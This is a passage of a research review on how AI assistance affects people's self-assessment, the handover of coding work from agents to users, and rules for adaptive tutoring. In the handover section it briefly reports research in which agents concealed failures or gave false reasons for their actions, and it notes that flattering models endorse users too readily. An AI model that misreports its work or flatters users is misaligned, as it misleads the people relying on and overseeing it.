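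In the first experiment, σ was 1.01 for people with AI, compared with 1.78 for people without AI in the earlier study. In the second experiment, it was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without it, but this difference is less certain because the plausible ranges overlap (0.93 to 1.36 with AI and 1.18 to 1.96 without it).

The model improves on the usual graph because it allows for luck in the scores. But it uses a single value of σ for each whole group, so it cannot show whether weak performers have less insight than strong ones, which was Kruger and Dunning's explanation. The raw difference also remains. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group with AI overestimated by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the model, this difference comes from a bias that everyone shares and from the limit of 20 on any estimate.

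A more basic problem with looking for the Dunning-Kruger pattern among AI users is that their scores are a poor measure of who is good at logic, because so many of them depended on the same system. Of the 246 people in the first experiment, 136 scored 14, 15 or 16, close to what ChatGPT scored by itself. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing. As Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, these results don't support the idea that AI strengthens the pattern. But to show that AI removes it, researchers would have to measure people's ability without AI and then see who misjudges their assisted score.

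### Judging what one could do alone

Two experiments come closer to the programmer's question of how well she would do by herself. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people practised with or without AI, then predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test without it. On average, people who had practised without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had practised with ordinary AI help underestimated theirs by 0.53. Three other groups, which had AI along with feedback or rewards meant to change how they used it, fell in between. The differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

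Average sensitivity (AUC) did not differ significantly either, at 0.75 after practice without AI and 0.70 after practice with it. But this comparison left out the 303 people who got everything right or everything wrong, because AUC requires at least one right and one wrong answer. The experiment does not rule out a small effect of AI on self-assessment, but it doesn't show that AI users greatly overestimated their abilities afterwards.

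By contrast, a study of the board game Othello suggests that some of the confidence people gain while using AI can last after they stop using it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), 111 people played the end of a game with an AI coach that had access to the best next move, while 100 others played without one. Everyone then played two more endgames alone. After an unaided round, the people who had used the coach rated their success higher than the others did, although they had not reliably played better. The study doesn't show how inaccurate their ratings were, because a rating of success can't be compared directly with a game score.

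### Misjudging how much time AI saves

To decide whether to delegate a task, people also have to judge the AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge the time AI saves, in three studies with 2,691 participants. The tasks all took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message.

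In one of the studies, some people predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI, and others did the tasks. The average predictions and results were as follows:

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Working with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |

People predicted their own speed well, so nearly all of the error was in their predictions about the AI. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a prompt and read the reply. On the easier tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. They also expected working alone to take more mental effort than it did (2.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 in practice), which gave them another reason to delegate.

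In the third study, experience with AI made one of these mistakes worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or no tasks, and then gave everyone two easy tasks on which AI was optional. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of these easy tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started alone. Working alone was faster, but people who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that it was.

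This is the most direct experimental support for the delegation loop described earlier, since using AI once made people more likely both to use it again and to hold a mistaken belief. But the experiment covered only a single session, and participants gave their opinions after choosing how to work, so some may have been justifying their choice. On such small tasks, writing a prompt can also take as much time as the AI saves, which is much less likely on a task that takes a programmer all afternoon.

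### Developers who felt faster

The best-known evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

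That result is now mainly historical as a measure of what AI can do, because it describes the tools of February to June 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, started in August 2025 with newer tools. AI cut task times by an estimated 18 per cent for ten of the original developers and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones. Both estimates were compatible with no effect, but METR believes the true gains were larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept tasks out of the experiment for that reason. METR therefore considers the data unreliable, though its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models probably speed developers up materially.

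Developers who feel faster with AI today probably are faster. They can also apparently predict which tasks AI will help with most, even when they misjudge how much it will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a 12 per cent speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 per cent overall.

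People may still exaggerate how much they gain from AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more cautious. The survey was not paired with an experiment, so no one knows how accurate the answers were.

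### Why people might misjudge themselves

One proposed cause is that people mistake reading a fluent answer for understanding the subject. Psychologists found a similar effect long before chatbots. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that instant AI answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people check their own thinking.

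Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested parts of this explanation in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 85 people each use one of four AI systems to study an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those who used a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. People judged their own understanding most accurately when they used a system that required more mental work. However, the systems differed in several ways and everyone used AI, so the experiment cannot show that fluency itself was responsible.

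Koch describes an experiment with 301 people that isolated one aspect of fluency, the length of the AI's explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. This is good evidence about trust in AI, but not about people's confidence in themselves. Koch also describes an experiment that measured self-confidence. People became more confident in their own judgements when the AI expressed more confidence, and some of this increase persisted after the AI was gone. Here the AI's tone could have mattered as much as the quality of its answers.

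A second possible cause is that people take credit for the AI's work. This is mostly an inference, and the evidence is mixed. The Othello players' ratings fit it, but Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment does not, because people's estimates of their unaided ability stayed steady. Research on writing also counts against it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI for an essay felt that it was less creative and less in their own voice, although they were as satisfied with it as people who had written without AI. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people's confidence in their own abilities fell as they wrote with AI, while their trust in the AI rose. Like an overconfident programmer, someone who loses confidence this way may delegate more, but because they doubt their own ability.

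The third possible explanation is that people who delegate everything never make the unaided attempts that would correct their beliefs. None of these experiments tested this directly, and attempts alone are not enough. People who attempted the 20 law-school problems without AI still overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, probably because no one told them which answers were wrong. In Yu and colleagues' third study, people who had just done two tasks alone then chose AI about as often as people who had done none alone.

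People therefore need to see the result of their attempt, so some training exercises ask them to predict their score and then show them the actual score.

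## Handing an unfinished task from an agent to its user

An agent can give its user a chance to test herself by stopping partway through a task and leaving the rest to her. How it should hand the work over depends on why it stopped.

In a takeover, the user has to finish a task that the agent cannot, so the agent should give her all the help it can. In a planned handover, the agent could finish the task but leaves part of it to the user so that she practises a skill or keeps up with how the project works. Because some difficulty is useful in this case, the agent should give her the facts she needs but not the solution.

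Confusing these purposes can do harm. If the shop is charging customers twice and the agent withholds its best guess about the fault so that the programmer can learn, it makes the emergency worse. If nothing is wrong and the agent hands her a function with the finished code attached, she has nothing to practise. It is plausible that planned handovers also make takeovers go better, because someone who regularly works on part of the code has less to relearn in an emergency, but this needs testing.

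### Reacting in time without understanding

To take over a task and act well, a person needs what researchers call situation awareness, which includes noticing what is going on, working out what it means and predicting what will happen next. People who leave a task to a machine tend to lose this awareness and then struggle when the machine fails. This is called the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links it to complacency and declining vigilance.

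Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and studied what happened when it failed. People with low awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it, and that inattention was probably not the whole explanation. If so, someone who reads everything an agent reports can still lose awareness of the situation.

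*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a related experiment with 30 people that separated four jobs a machine can do: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. People recovered worse from failures when the machine had been carrying out the task, the job programmers most readily give to coding agents.

Driving researchers have measured how far understanding can lag behind reaction. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people in a simulator. Some of them read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway, until an alert told them to take over. After a very distracting drive, 90 per cent of drivers had reached each of these points within the time shown:

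| Action | Time after the alert |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

By the measures in the first three rows, the takeover was complete after about eight seconds, although some drivers had not yet checked their speed or what was behind them. A glance at a mirror is only an indirect sign of understanding, and manual drivers also needed time to make these checks. But the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer than the manual drivers. Even people who had watched the road while the car drove itself reacted later than manual drivers.

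The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports similar behaviour among 97 drivers in two simulators. They rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover alert. Those who had been using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it as they began to drive, so a quick takeover could still be a poor one. Some drivers took longer than the ten seconds that regulations allow for automated lane-keeping systems. The study recommends that cars give clearer information about why they are handing over.

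Giving drivers more time to take over from an automated vehicle helps only up to a point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that drivers have low awareness when they get seven seconds, a common allowance in experiments. In the studies it compared, drivers took over in an average of 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowances left them another six seconds. But with a much longer allowance, drivers may think the request to take over is a false alarm and ignore it.

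These figures do not carry over to coding, where a programmer may need minutes or hours to understand a fault. Coding has the same measurement problem, though, because how soon she opens a file or types a command shows little about whether she understands the fault.

### The steps of a handover

Researchers and companies have proposed or built parts of a handover procedure for AI agents, but the full sequence below combines those parts and still needs testing.

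The agent first has to choose where to stop, and a good place is after a complete unit of work and before a real decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents finish a logical unit and then present all of its changes together, so that the user can judge them as a whole. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) offers some guidance on which decisions to leave to the user. The four early adopters whose writings it examines let agents suggest alternatives but made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves. Stopping too often tires the user until she approves everything without looking, but an agent that stops too late has already made the decisions worth practising. In a takeover the agent can't pick a convenient moment, but it can still stop early, for example after two failed fixes rather than ten.

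Before handing over, the agent has to leave the work in a safe state. For the programmer, the shop should be running the last version that worked, the unfinished change should be in a separate copy of the code, and no database update should be half done. During the double-charging fault, the agent might have to turn off card payments for a while. Driving shows why this matters. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes drivers who braked after an alert but did nothing else to avoid a collision, and cites researchers who recommend that in some situations the car should stop by itself without asking the driver to take over. Software can often be paused, unlike a car on a motorway, so an agent should rarely need to hand over something that is still changing.

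The agent then reports the goal, the changes it has made, the decisions still open and anything it is unsure about. In the payment example, the goal is to stop duplicate charges. The agent has changed how the shop retries payments and has undone one of its two fixes. Someone has to decide how to refund the affected customers. The agent could not reproduce the fault, so its explanation may be wrong.

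The agent's doubts may be the most useful part of its report, but the user cannot count on the agent to include them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, so the user also needs the test results and a log of what the agent did. In a planned handover, a report can also include so much that it gives away the answer. The user is less likely to simply adopt the agent's view if she writes down her own first.

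Next, the user needs time to rebuild her understanding. Reading a report is largely passive, so she might also follow one payment through the code and predict the result of a test before running it. If her prediction is wrong, she probably needs longer. She may skip this step because she is in a hurry or the report seems clear.

The agent can then assign the user a specific piece of the task, telling her what to write, where it goes, what it must do and how to check that it works. She may hand the piece back if it is too large, and she will practise little besides typing if it is trivial. When she takes over an unfinished task, she should do what is needed to rescue it and leave the rest to the agent.

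Finally, the agent should review her work by running the tests, pointing out any problem and letting her correct it. If it silently rewrites her code, she never learns that she made a mistake. Undeserved praise can also hide mistakes, so tests are a better check than the agent's opinion. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that flattering AI models endorse users' actions more often than other people would, and that users trust these models more than less flattering ones.

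### Pieces that Claude Code leaves for the user

Anthropic has built part of such a procedure into its coding agent, Claude Code. *Output styles*, a page of the current documentation, describes an optional Learning style in which Claude writes the routine code. It leaves a few lines for the user when the code involves a real design decision, such as error handling, the choice of a data structure, or business rules with more than one valid approach.

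Claude marks the place with a `TODO(human)` comment and asks the user to write the missing code, explaining what it has already built and what she should consider. Then it waits. When she says she has finished, it gives her one short comment on her code, labeled "Insight", and continues the task. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic described the pieces only as small and strategic. The current version is clearer about how Claude should choose them.

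The style consists of instructions to the model, and nothing enforces them. It also does not apply to most subagents (helper agents that do parts of a job), so the code they write may leave nothing for the user to complete. The documentation does not describe any check that the user understands the surrounding code, or any rule for adjusting the difficulty based on their answers.

Suppose the programmer asks Claude to make the shop resend a payment request when the payment company does not reply. Either the request never arrived, or the payment went through and the reply was lost. To avoid charging customers twice, the shop attaches a reference to each request. If the payment company receives the same reference again, it repeats its first answer instead of making another charge. Claude writes the timer, the retries and the tests, and leaves her to write the roughly five lines that choose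 the reference.

This piece is well chosen because the obvious answers have faults that she can discover. If she creates a new reference for every request, a missing reply leads to a second charge. If she uses the order number, a customer whose bank refuses one card cannot pay for that order with another, because the payment company keeps repeating the refusal. She can solve both problems by creating a new reference for each press of the "pay" button and reusing it for automatic retries, though she still has to think about customers who press the button twice. To choose well, she has to understand how a payment moves through the system, which she would also need to know in an emergency.

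A bad choice from the same task would be the function that copies 20 fields from the payment company's reply into the shop's own format. It would take longer to write than the five lines above, but she could write it without understanding what most of the fields were for.

No published trial appears to have tested whether the Learning style improves skill, and the documentation cites none. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's experiment with the Trio library, but it compared having an AI assistant with having none. A direct test would randomly assign programmers to the Learning style or the default style for several weeks, then have both groups debug comparable code without AI.

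### Writing code compared with reviewing it

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a related question. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and gave them up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject its changes. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short explanations or generic examples of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

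The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from any extracts in the questions. The average scores were:

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names and elements that appear in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Recognise which of two equivalent extracts is their own | 59% | 96% |
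| Identify the purpose of an extract | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if an extract changed | 74% | 75% |

The gap was widest when students had to recognise their own code, where guessing would score 50 per cent. That question favours people who typed the code, so the gap in identifying the code's purpose is better evidence that the agent users understood less. The groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably the closest of the four question types to debugging. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved.

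The students then had 20 minutes to extend their game with coloured symbols, a reset button and another way to win. They could all use the chatbot but not the agent, so this did not test fully unaided performance. After adjustment for background quiz scores, the agent group did about four percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. Their statistical model estimates that the agent users gained 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost 20 from understanding it less well. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers could not randomly assign understanding, so students who understood their code better may have been better at extending it for other reasons too.

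Carefully reviewing an agent's changes may not fully replace writing them oneself. Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, while those who let changes through by sending their next prompt averaged 62 per cent. The careful reviewers still scored lower than the average chatbot user, who got about 84 per cent. The two agent subgroups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers had also done better on the background quiz.

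Users nevertheless preferred the agent. They found it more helpful and easier to use, although they recognised that they understood their code less well. Even the chatbot users rated their preference for using the agent in new tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot and 4.1 for being able to switch between the two.

The students' ratings of their own understanding tracked their comprehension scores, so their preference does not seem to have come from mistakenly believing that they understood everything. One student asked why they should learn all this when the AI could build it. The question is reasonable for a game that no one will have to maintain, but less so for a payment system. Users may accept occasional handovers more readily than a tool that makes them write everything, especially if they see why they will need the knowledge later.

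### Keeping a map of the project

Another approach is to let the agent write the code but keep the user's understanding of the project up to date. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows a live diagram of the project beside the chat with the agent. Each box represents something the software does, and arrows with labels such as "feeds into" show how the parts work together. Boxes blink while the agent is working on them, and those it has changed stay highlighted until the next request. Users can click a box to see details or request a change.

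Chou and colleagues tested the diagram by randomly assigning 16 developers to work with or without it. Everyone used the same agent for three tasks in an open-source text-formatting library, with each task building on the last. All of them completed every task within the 15 minutes allowed, but both groups scored low on the main test of how well they understood the features they had just built. The median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it.

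The diagram may have changed what people understood. Its users scored higher on how parts of the project related to one another (a median of 7.5 out of 18, compared with 4.0) but lower on the exact location of code (0.5 out of 5, compared with 2.0). With eight people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. Participants could also look at their interface during the test, so the diagram users may have read some of the relationships off the screen. The test therefore did not measure how much they would have known without the diagram.

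The clearest difference was in speed. People without the diagram typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. That would be valuable on a long project, but the speed comparison was one of many exploratory ones and needs repeating with more people.

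All eight people who used the diagram said they had still accepted at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them. They typed 43 of their 47 requests into the chat and used the diagram mainly to look around.

Some developers have stricter habits. One practitioner described by Ververs and colleagues undoes an agent's work if he does not understand it. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". These individual reports do not show whether the habits work. But rewriting a function can expose a gap in understanding that a diagram might leave hidden, and it is a small version of the regular manual practice that people do in other skilled jobs.

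## Rules for increasing and withdrawing help

An agent that leaves its user a few lines of code to write has to decide how much to help when she gets stuck. If it explains the solution at once, she loses the practice, but if it only asks her questions, she may get nowhere. Researchers who build tutoring software call this choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. They do not yet know which conditions call for more help and which for less.

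Under the long-standing contingent shift rule, a tutor gives more help after a learner fails and less after she succeeds. Early support came from Wood and Middleton (1975), who studied young children learning to assemble a puzzle. VanLehn (2007) reports that the children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly demonstrated the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The tutors seem to have chosen their own methods, so those who adjusted their help may also have been better teachers in other ways.

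The rule depends on recognising success, which can be hard. A learner may succeed only because of the help, and a tutor working through a chat window may not see her attempt.

### Estimating skill from answers

Tutoring software can estimate skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994). It treats a skill as something a learner either knows or does not know, and after each answer it updates the probability that she knows it. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* lists the four numbers that the method needs:

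- P, the initial probability that she knows the skill
- G, the guess rate, which is the chance that someone without the skill answers correctly
- S, the slip rate, which is the chance that someone with the skill makes a mistake
- T, the chance that someone without the skill learns it at each opportunity

After a correct answer, the new estimate is:

P(1 − S) / [P(1 − S) + (1 − P)G]

Suppose P is 0.4, S is 0.1 and G is 0.2. Out of 100 such learners, 40 know the skill, and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 don't know it, but 12 of them guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers come from learners who know the skill, and a correct answer raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.75. A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 0.08. The method then allows for learning during the attempt. If T is 0.1, it adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.775.

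Now suppose everyone has help that gives people without the skill a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly. The same 36 skilled learners get the answer right, but so do 54 of the 60 without the skill. Only 36 of the 90 correct answers come from people with the skill, so a correct answer with this help leaves the estimate at 0.4 and provides no information about skill.

Software that ignored the help and kept using a guess rate of 0.2 would raise its estimate from 0.4 to 0.98 after three assisted successes in a row, even without the learning step. It might then withdraw help from someone who had never solved a problem alone.

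*KT Learning Lab 1* describes several limits that researchers have proposed to stop the method from producing nonsense. Corbett and Anderson wanted a guess rate below 0.3. Others allowed up to 0.5, or required the guess and slip rates to add up to less than 1. In the example with help, they add up to exactly 1, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is evidence of whether the user has the skill.

A tutor therefore needs to record how much help came before each success. Treating every request for help as a failure would underrate people who ask for a solution only to check their own. The method also assumes that T stays constant, although someone who copies an answer probably learns less from it than someone who works it out. Occasional unaided attempts give much clearer evidence of skill.

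### Asking about decisions before writing code

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built the contingent shift rule into CoMeT, a programming environment with an AI tutor. They distinguish the amount of work the tutor does from metacognitive demand, which is what the learner must decide, explain or judge before getting help. CoMeT is designed to vary the amount of work the tutor does while keeping metacognitive demand roughly constant. The tutor may write a whole program, but it first has to ask the learner about the decisions the program depends on.

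Hou and colleagues listed those decisions in advance for each task. In one task, learners write a program that calculates a bus fare. Children under 13 and people aged 60 or over pay $0.60, and everyone else pays $1.40. Travel before 9am or from 5pm onwards costs another $0.30, except for children and seniors, and a stored-value card takes $0.20 off. Learners have to decide:

- whether exactly 9:00 counts as peak time
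- which fare applies at exactly 13 and exactly 60
- whether the card discount comes before or after the peak surcharge
- what should happen if a fare would fall below zero

CoMeT keeps track of the decisions that are still open and, separately, of how much help it is giving. The open decisions change like this:

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ \ cₜ

Here Uₜ is the set of open decisions at turn t, and cₜ is the set of decisions the learner settled in their latest message. The backslash removes the settled decisions from the open ones.

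The amount of help depends on the tutor's position on a ladder, and each step of the ladder is a rung. If rₜ is the current rung, the next one is:

- 1, if the learner took up the last piece of help
- rₜ + 1, if the tutor gave help and the learner did not take it up
- rₜ, otherwise, for example after a simple question that the tutor can just answer

CoMeT tracks a learner's progress on a decision separately from whether the decision is settled. When the learner makes progress without settling it, CoMeT can reduce its help and keep the decision open.

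The tutor asks about a decision up to three times and then concedes it, which means that it makes the choice itself and carries on. For the 9:00 decision, the ladder looks like this:

| Rung | What the tutor does | In the bus-fare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer lies | Asks whether exactly 9:00 is peak or off-peak, and points to the words "before 9am" |
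| 2 | Narrows the question with a specific hint | Asks whether 9:00 itself is before 9 |
| 3 | Works through a similar case and asks the learner to apply it | Explains that a shop with free delivery above $50 still charges for delivery on a $50 order |
| Concession | Makes the decision, gives a reason and builds the code | Treats 9:00 as off-peak, because "before 9am" excludes it |

Suppose a learner asks CoMeT to write the program. All four decisions are open and the tutor is on rung 1, so it asks about 9:00. When she tells it to just write the code, it moves to rung 2. When she says she is not sure, it moves to rung 3. After the delivery example, she writes that 9:00 must be off-peak. That decision is no longer open, so the tutor returns to rung 1 for the next one, such as the fare at exactly 13. If she had still been stuck, the tutor would have conceded the 9:00 decision but not the other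 three.

The task's three test cases use 8:00 and noon, so a program can pass them however it treats 9:00. A learner who only checked that the AI's code passed might never notice that 9:00 required a decision, even though that decision changes an adult's fare from $1.40 to $1.70.

CoMeT has some practical weaknesses. It checks whether a message settles a decision by comparing it with prewritten text patterns. If none match, the AI model judges whether the learner has resolved the difficulty, and if that is unclear, a long enough message counts as take-up. The paper also describes three asks, but the ladder prompts in its appendix have the AI concede after two, so it is not entirely clear how many asks participants received.

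### Testing CoMeT against two simpler tutors

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT's contingent tutor with two other tutors. An answering tutor gave explanations and wrote code whenever the learner asked. A question-only tutor left every decision to the learner, unless she said she was giving up or had gone through too many rounds of questions. The contingent tutor had the same safety rule. All three ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

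The study included 131 adults, who each did three short Python tasks in one sitting, with a different tutor for each task. Hou and colleagues varied the order of the tutors. The main results were:

| | Answering | Contingent | Question-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard learners had to think (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| How hard they had to think about the approach (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
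| Frustration (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 5.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put work into the learner's workspace | 24% | 48% | 9% |
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 60% | 6% | 16% |

The contingent tutor made people think roughly as hard as the question-only tutor did, and harder than the answering tutor did. It was less frustrating than the question-only tutor, although the evidence is mixed. When participants had to name the most frustrating tutor, 40 chose the contingent tutor, 40 the question-only tutor and 18 the answering tutor.

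A fair conclusion from Hou and colleagues' study is that the contingent tutor did a lot of the work, usually in smaller pieces. It placed plans or code in the learner's workspace in 48 per cent of sessions, compared with 24 per cent for the answering tutor. Hou and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it excludes code written in the chat, where the answering tutor often put its code. The answering tutor produced a complete program in 60 per cent of sessions.

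The contingent tutor surrendered the full answer in one session in sixteen and the question-only tutor in one in six, but these figures count a surrender only when the safety rule took effect. The contingent tutor also wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about the same as the answering tutor's 0.84. Many of these presumably came after learners had made the decisions themselves, or after the tutor had conceded them one at a time. The comparison shows that fewer people reached the point of giving up with the contingent tutor, but not that the others wrote their programs alone.

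The study did not test whether participants could write a comparable program without a tutor, either that day or later. Participants rated their chances of writing the program again alone at 3.33 out of 5 after using the contingent tutor and 3.13 after the answering tutor. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and no one checked whether the ratings were accurate. Extra thinking may well increase learning, but it doesn't guarantee it. Hou and colleagues cite a similar study in which an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that could not write code both raised scores during the task, but neither increased what students learned.

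The analysis also left out 30 people who started but did not finish all three tasks. If some of them left because they were frustrated, the results understate the harm of withholding help. Hou and colleagues propose using CoMeT throughout a course and then testing students later without it.

### Deciding when the learner has taken up help

The contingent shift rule relies on learners answering the tutor's questions, but learners often ignored CoMeT's. Their next message resolved the difficulty after 37 per cent of CoMeT's first questions, 28 per cent of its second questions and 22 per cent of its third.

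The contingent tutor nevertheless decided 551 times that a learner had taken up its help, and returned to rung 1. Hou and colleagues coded what the learner had written in 515 of these fading episodes. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program. In the rest, the learner had said that everything was fine, asked the tutor to do the work or written about something else.

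To judge whether the tutor had been right to reduce its help, Hou and colleagues counted how many of the decisions still open at that moment it later had to concede. It conceded 30 per cent after learners had explained a decision, 26 per cent after they had pasted in work, 20 per cent after they had only said that they were fine, and 65 per cent after they had written about a different decision.

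Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor can safely reduce help if the learner's message is about the right decision, even if the message contains little. Overall, the tutor later conceded 29 per cent of open decisions after relevant messages and 40 per cent after irrelevant ones. This is useful to designers because CoMeT's length rule could count a long message about the wrong decision as take-up. But the 65 per cent figure comes from only 20 open decisions, and the 40 per cent figure from 72.

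A later concession is also a weak measure of whether the learner needed more help. A learner who says everything is fine and moves on may give the tutor no further chance to concede anything, whether or not she understood. Relevance may justify returning to a lighter hint for the next few minutes, but a tutor deciding whether she has the skill needs to see her use it.

### The costs of withholding help

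Hou and colleagues detected signs of distress in 16 per cent of sessions with the question-only tutor, 8 per cent with the contingent tutor and 1 per cent with the answering tutor. They also cite a classroom study in which pupils using a question-only agent did the minimum at first and eventually refused to take part.

Hou and colleagues cite research in English writing classes where step-by-step AI support made students more accurate during the lesson but left those with lower proficiency dependent on it. A student who needs a hint for every step can complete one task without being able to start the next. In another classroom study they cite, closely adjusted support raised achievement only when teachers gave help infrequently.

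People can also bypass the restrictions. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 885 programming students had a chatbot that explained concepts but withheld code, and a "See Solution" button that turned this restriction off. Half the students used the button at least once, and 14 per cent used it on all three problems. Students in the bottom quarter of exam results were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it on all three.

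Students who were already struggling had more reason to look at solutions, so this does not show that seeing them made students worse. Some looked to check their work or see another approach, while others were short of time or admitted to being lazy. The share of students who used the button, one half, may also be higher than usual, because the course allowed it and the chatbot could not see the problem description. For the first problem, the instructions told students to ask the chatbot for code that it would refuse to write. The lowest share for any problem was 17 per cent.

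A restricted tutor without such a button may lose its users to other tools. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues randomly assigned 132 programming students to four AI assistants, none of which was supposed to provide complete solutions. Two asked guiding questions and two gave brief explanations. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat. One student described the questioning assistant with access to the code as "super rigid", and students rated it lowest for helping them finish, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others.

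Seven of that assistant's 30 users turned to another chatbot, compared with 20 of the 132 students overall. The differences between the four groups could easily be due to chance, and the figures rely on students' own reports. A course instructor describes the same problem in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026). His class of about fifteen had a tutor that asked questions instead of giving answers. It worked very well for students willing to engage but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

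Other students rarely ask for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students practised mathematics on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which offered hints and questions instead of answers. Although 96 per cent of the students tried the tutor at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reports that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to talk the tutor into giving them the answer.

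The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gain from using Khan Academy without AI. This is weak evidence about what Khanmigo's hints can do, because most students rarely saw them. A rule that adjusts help based on learners' messages can't work for learners who don't send any.

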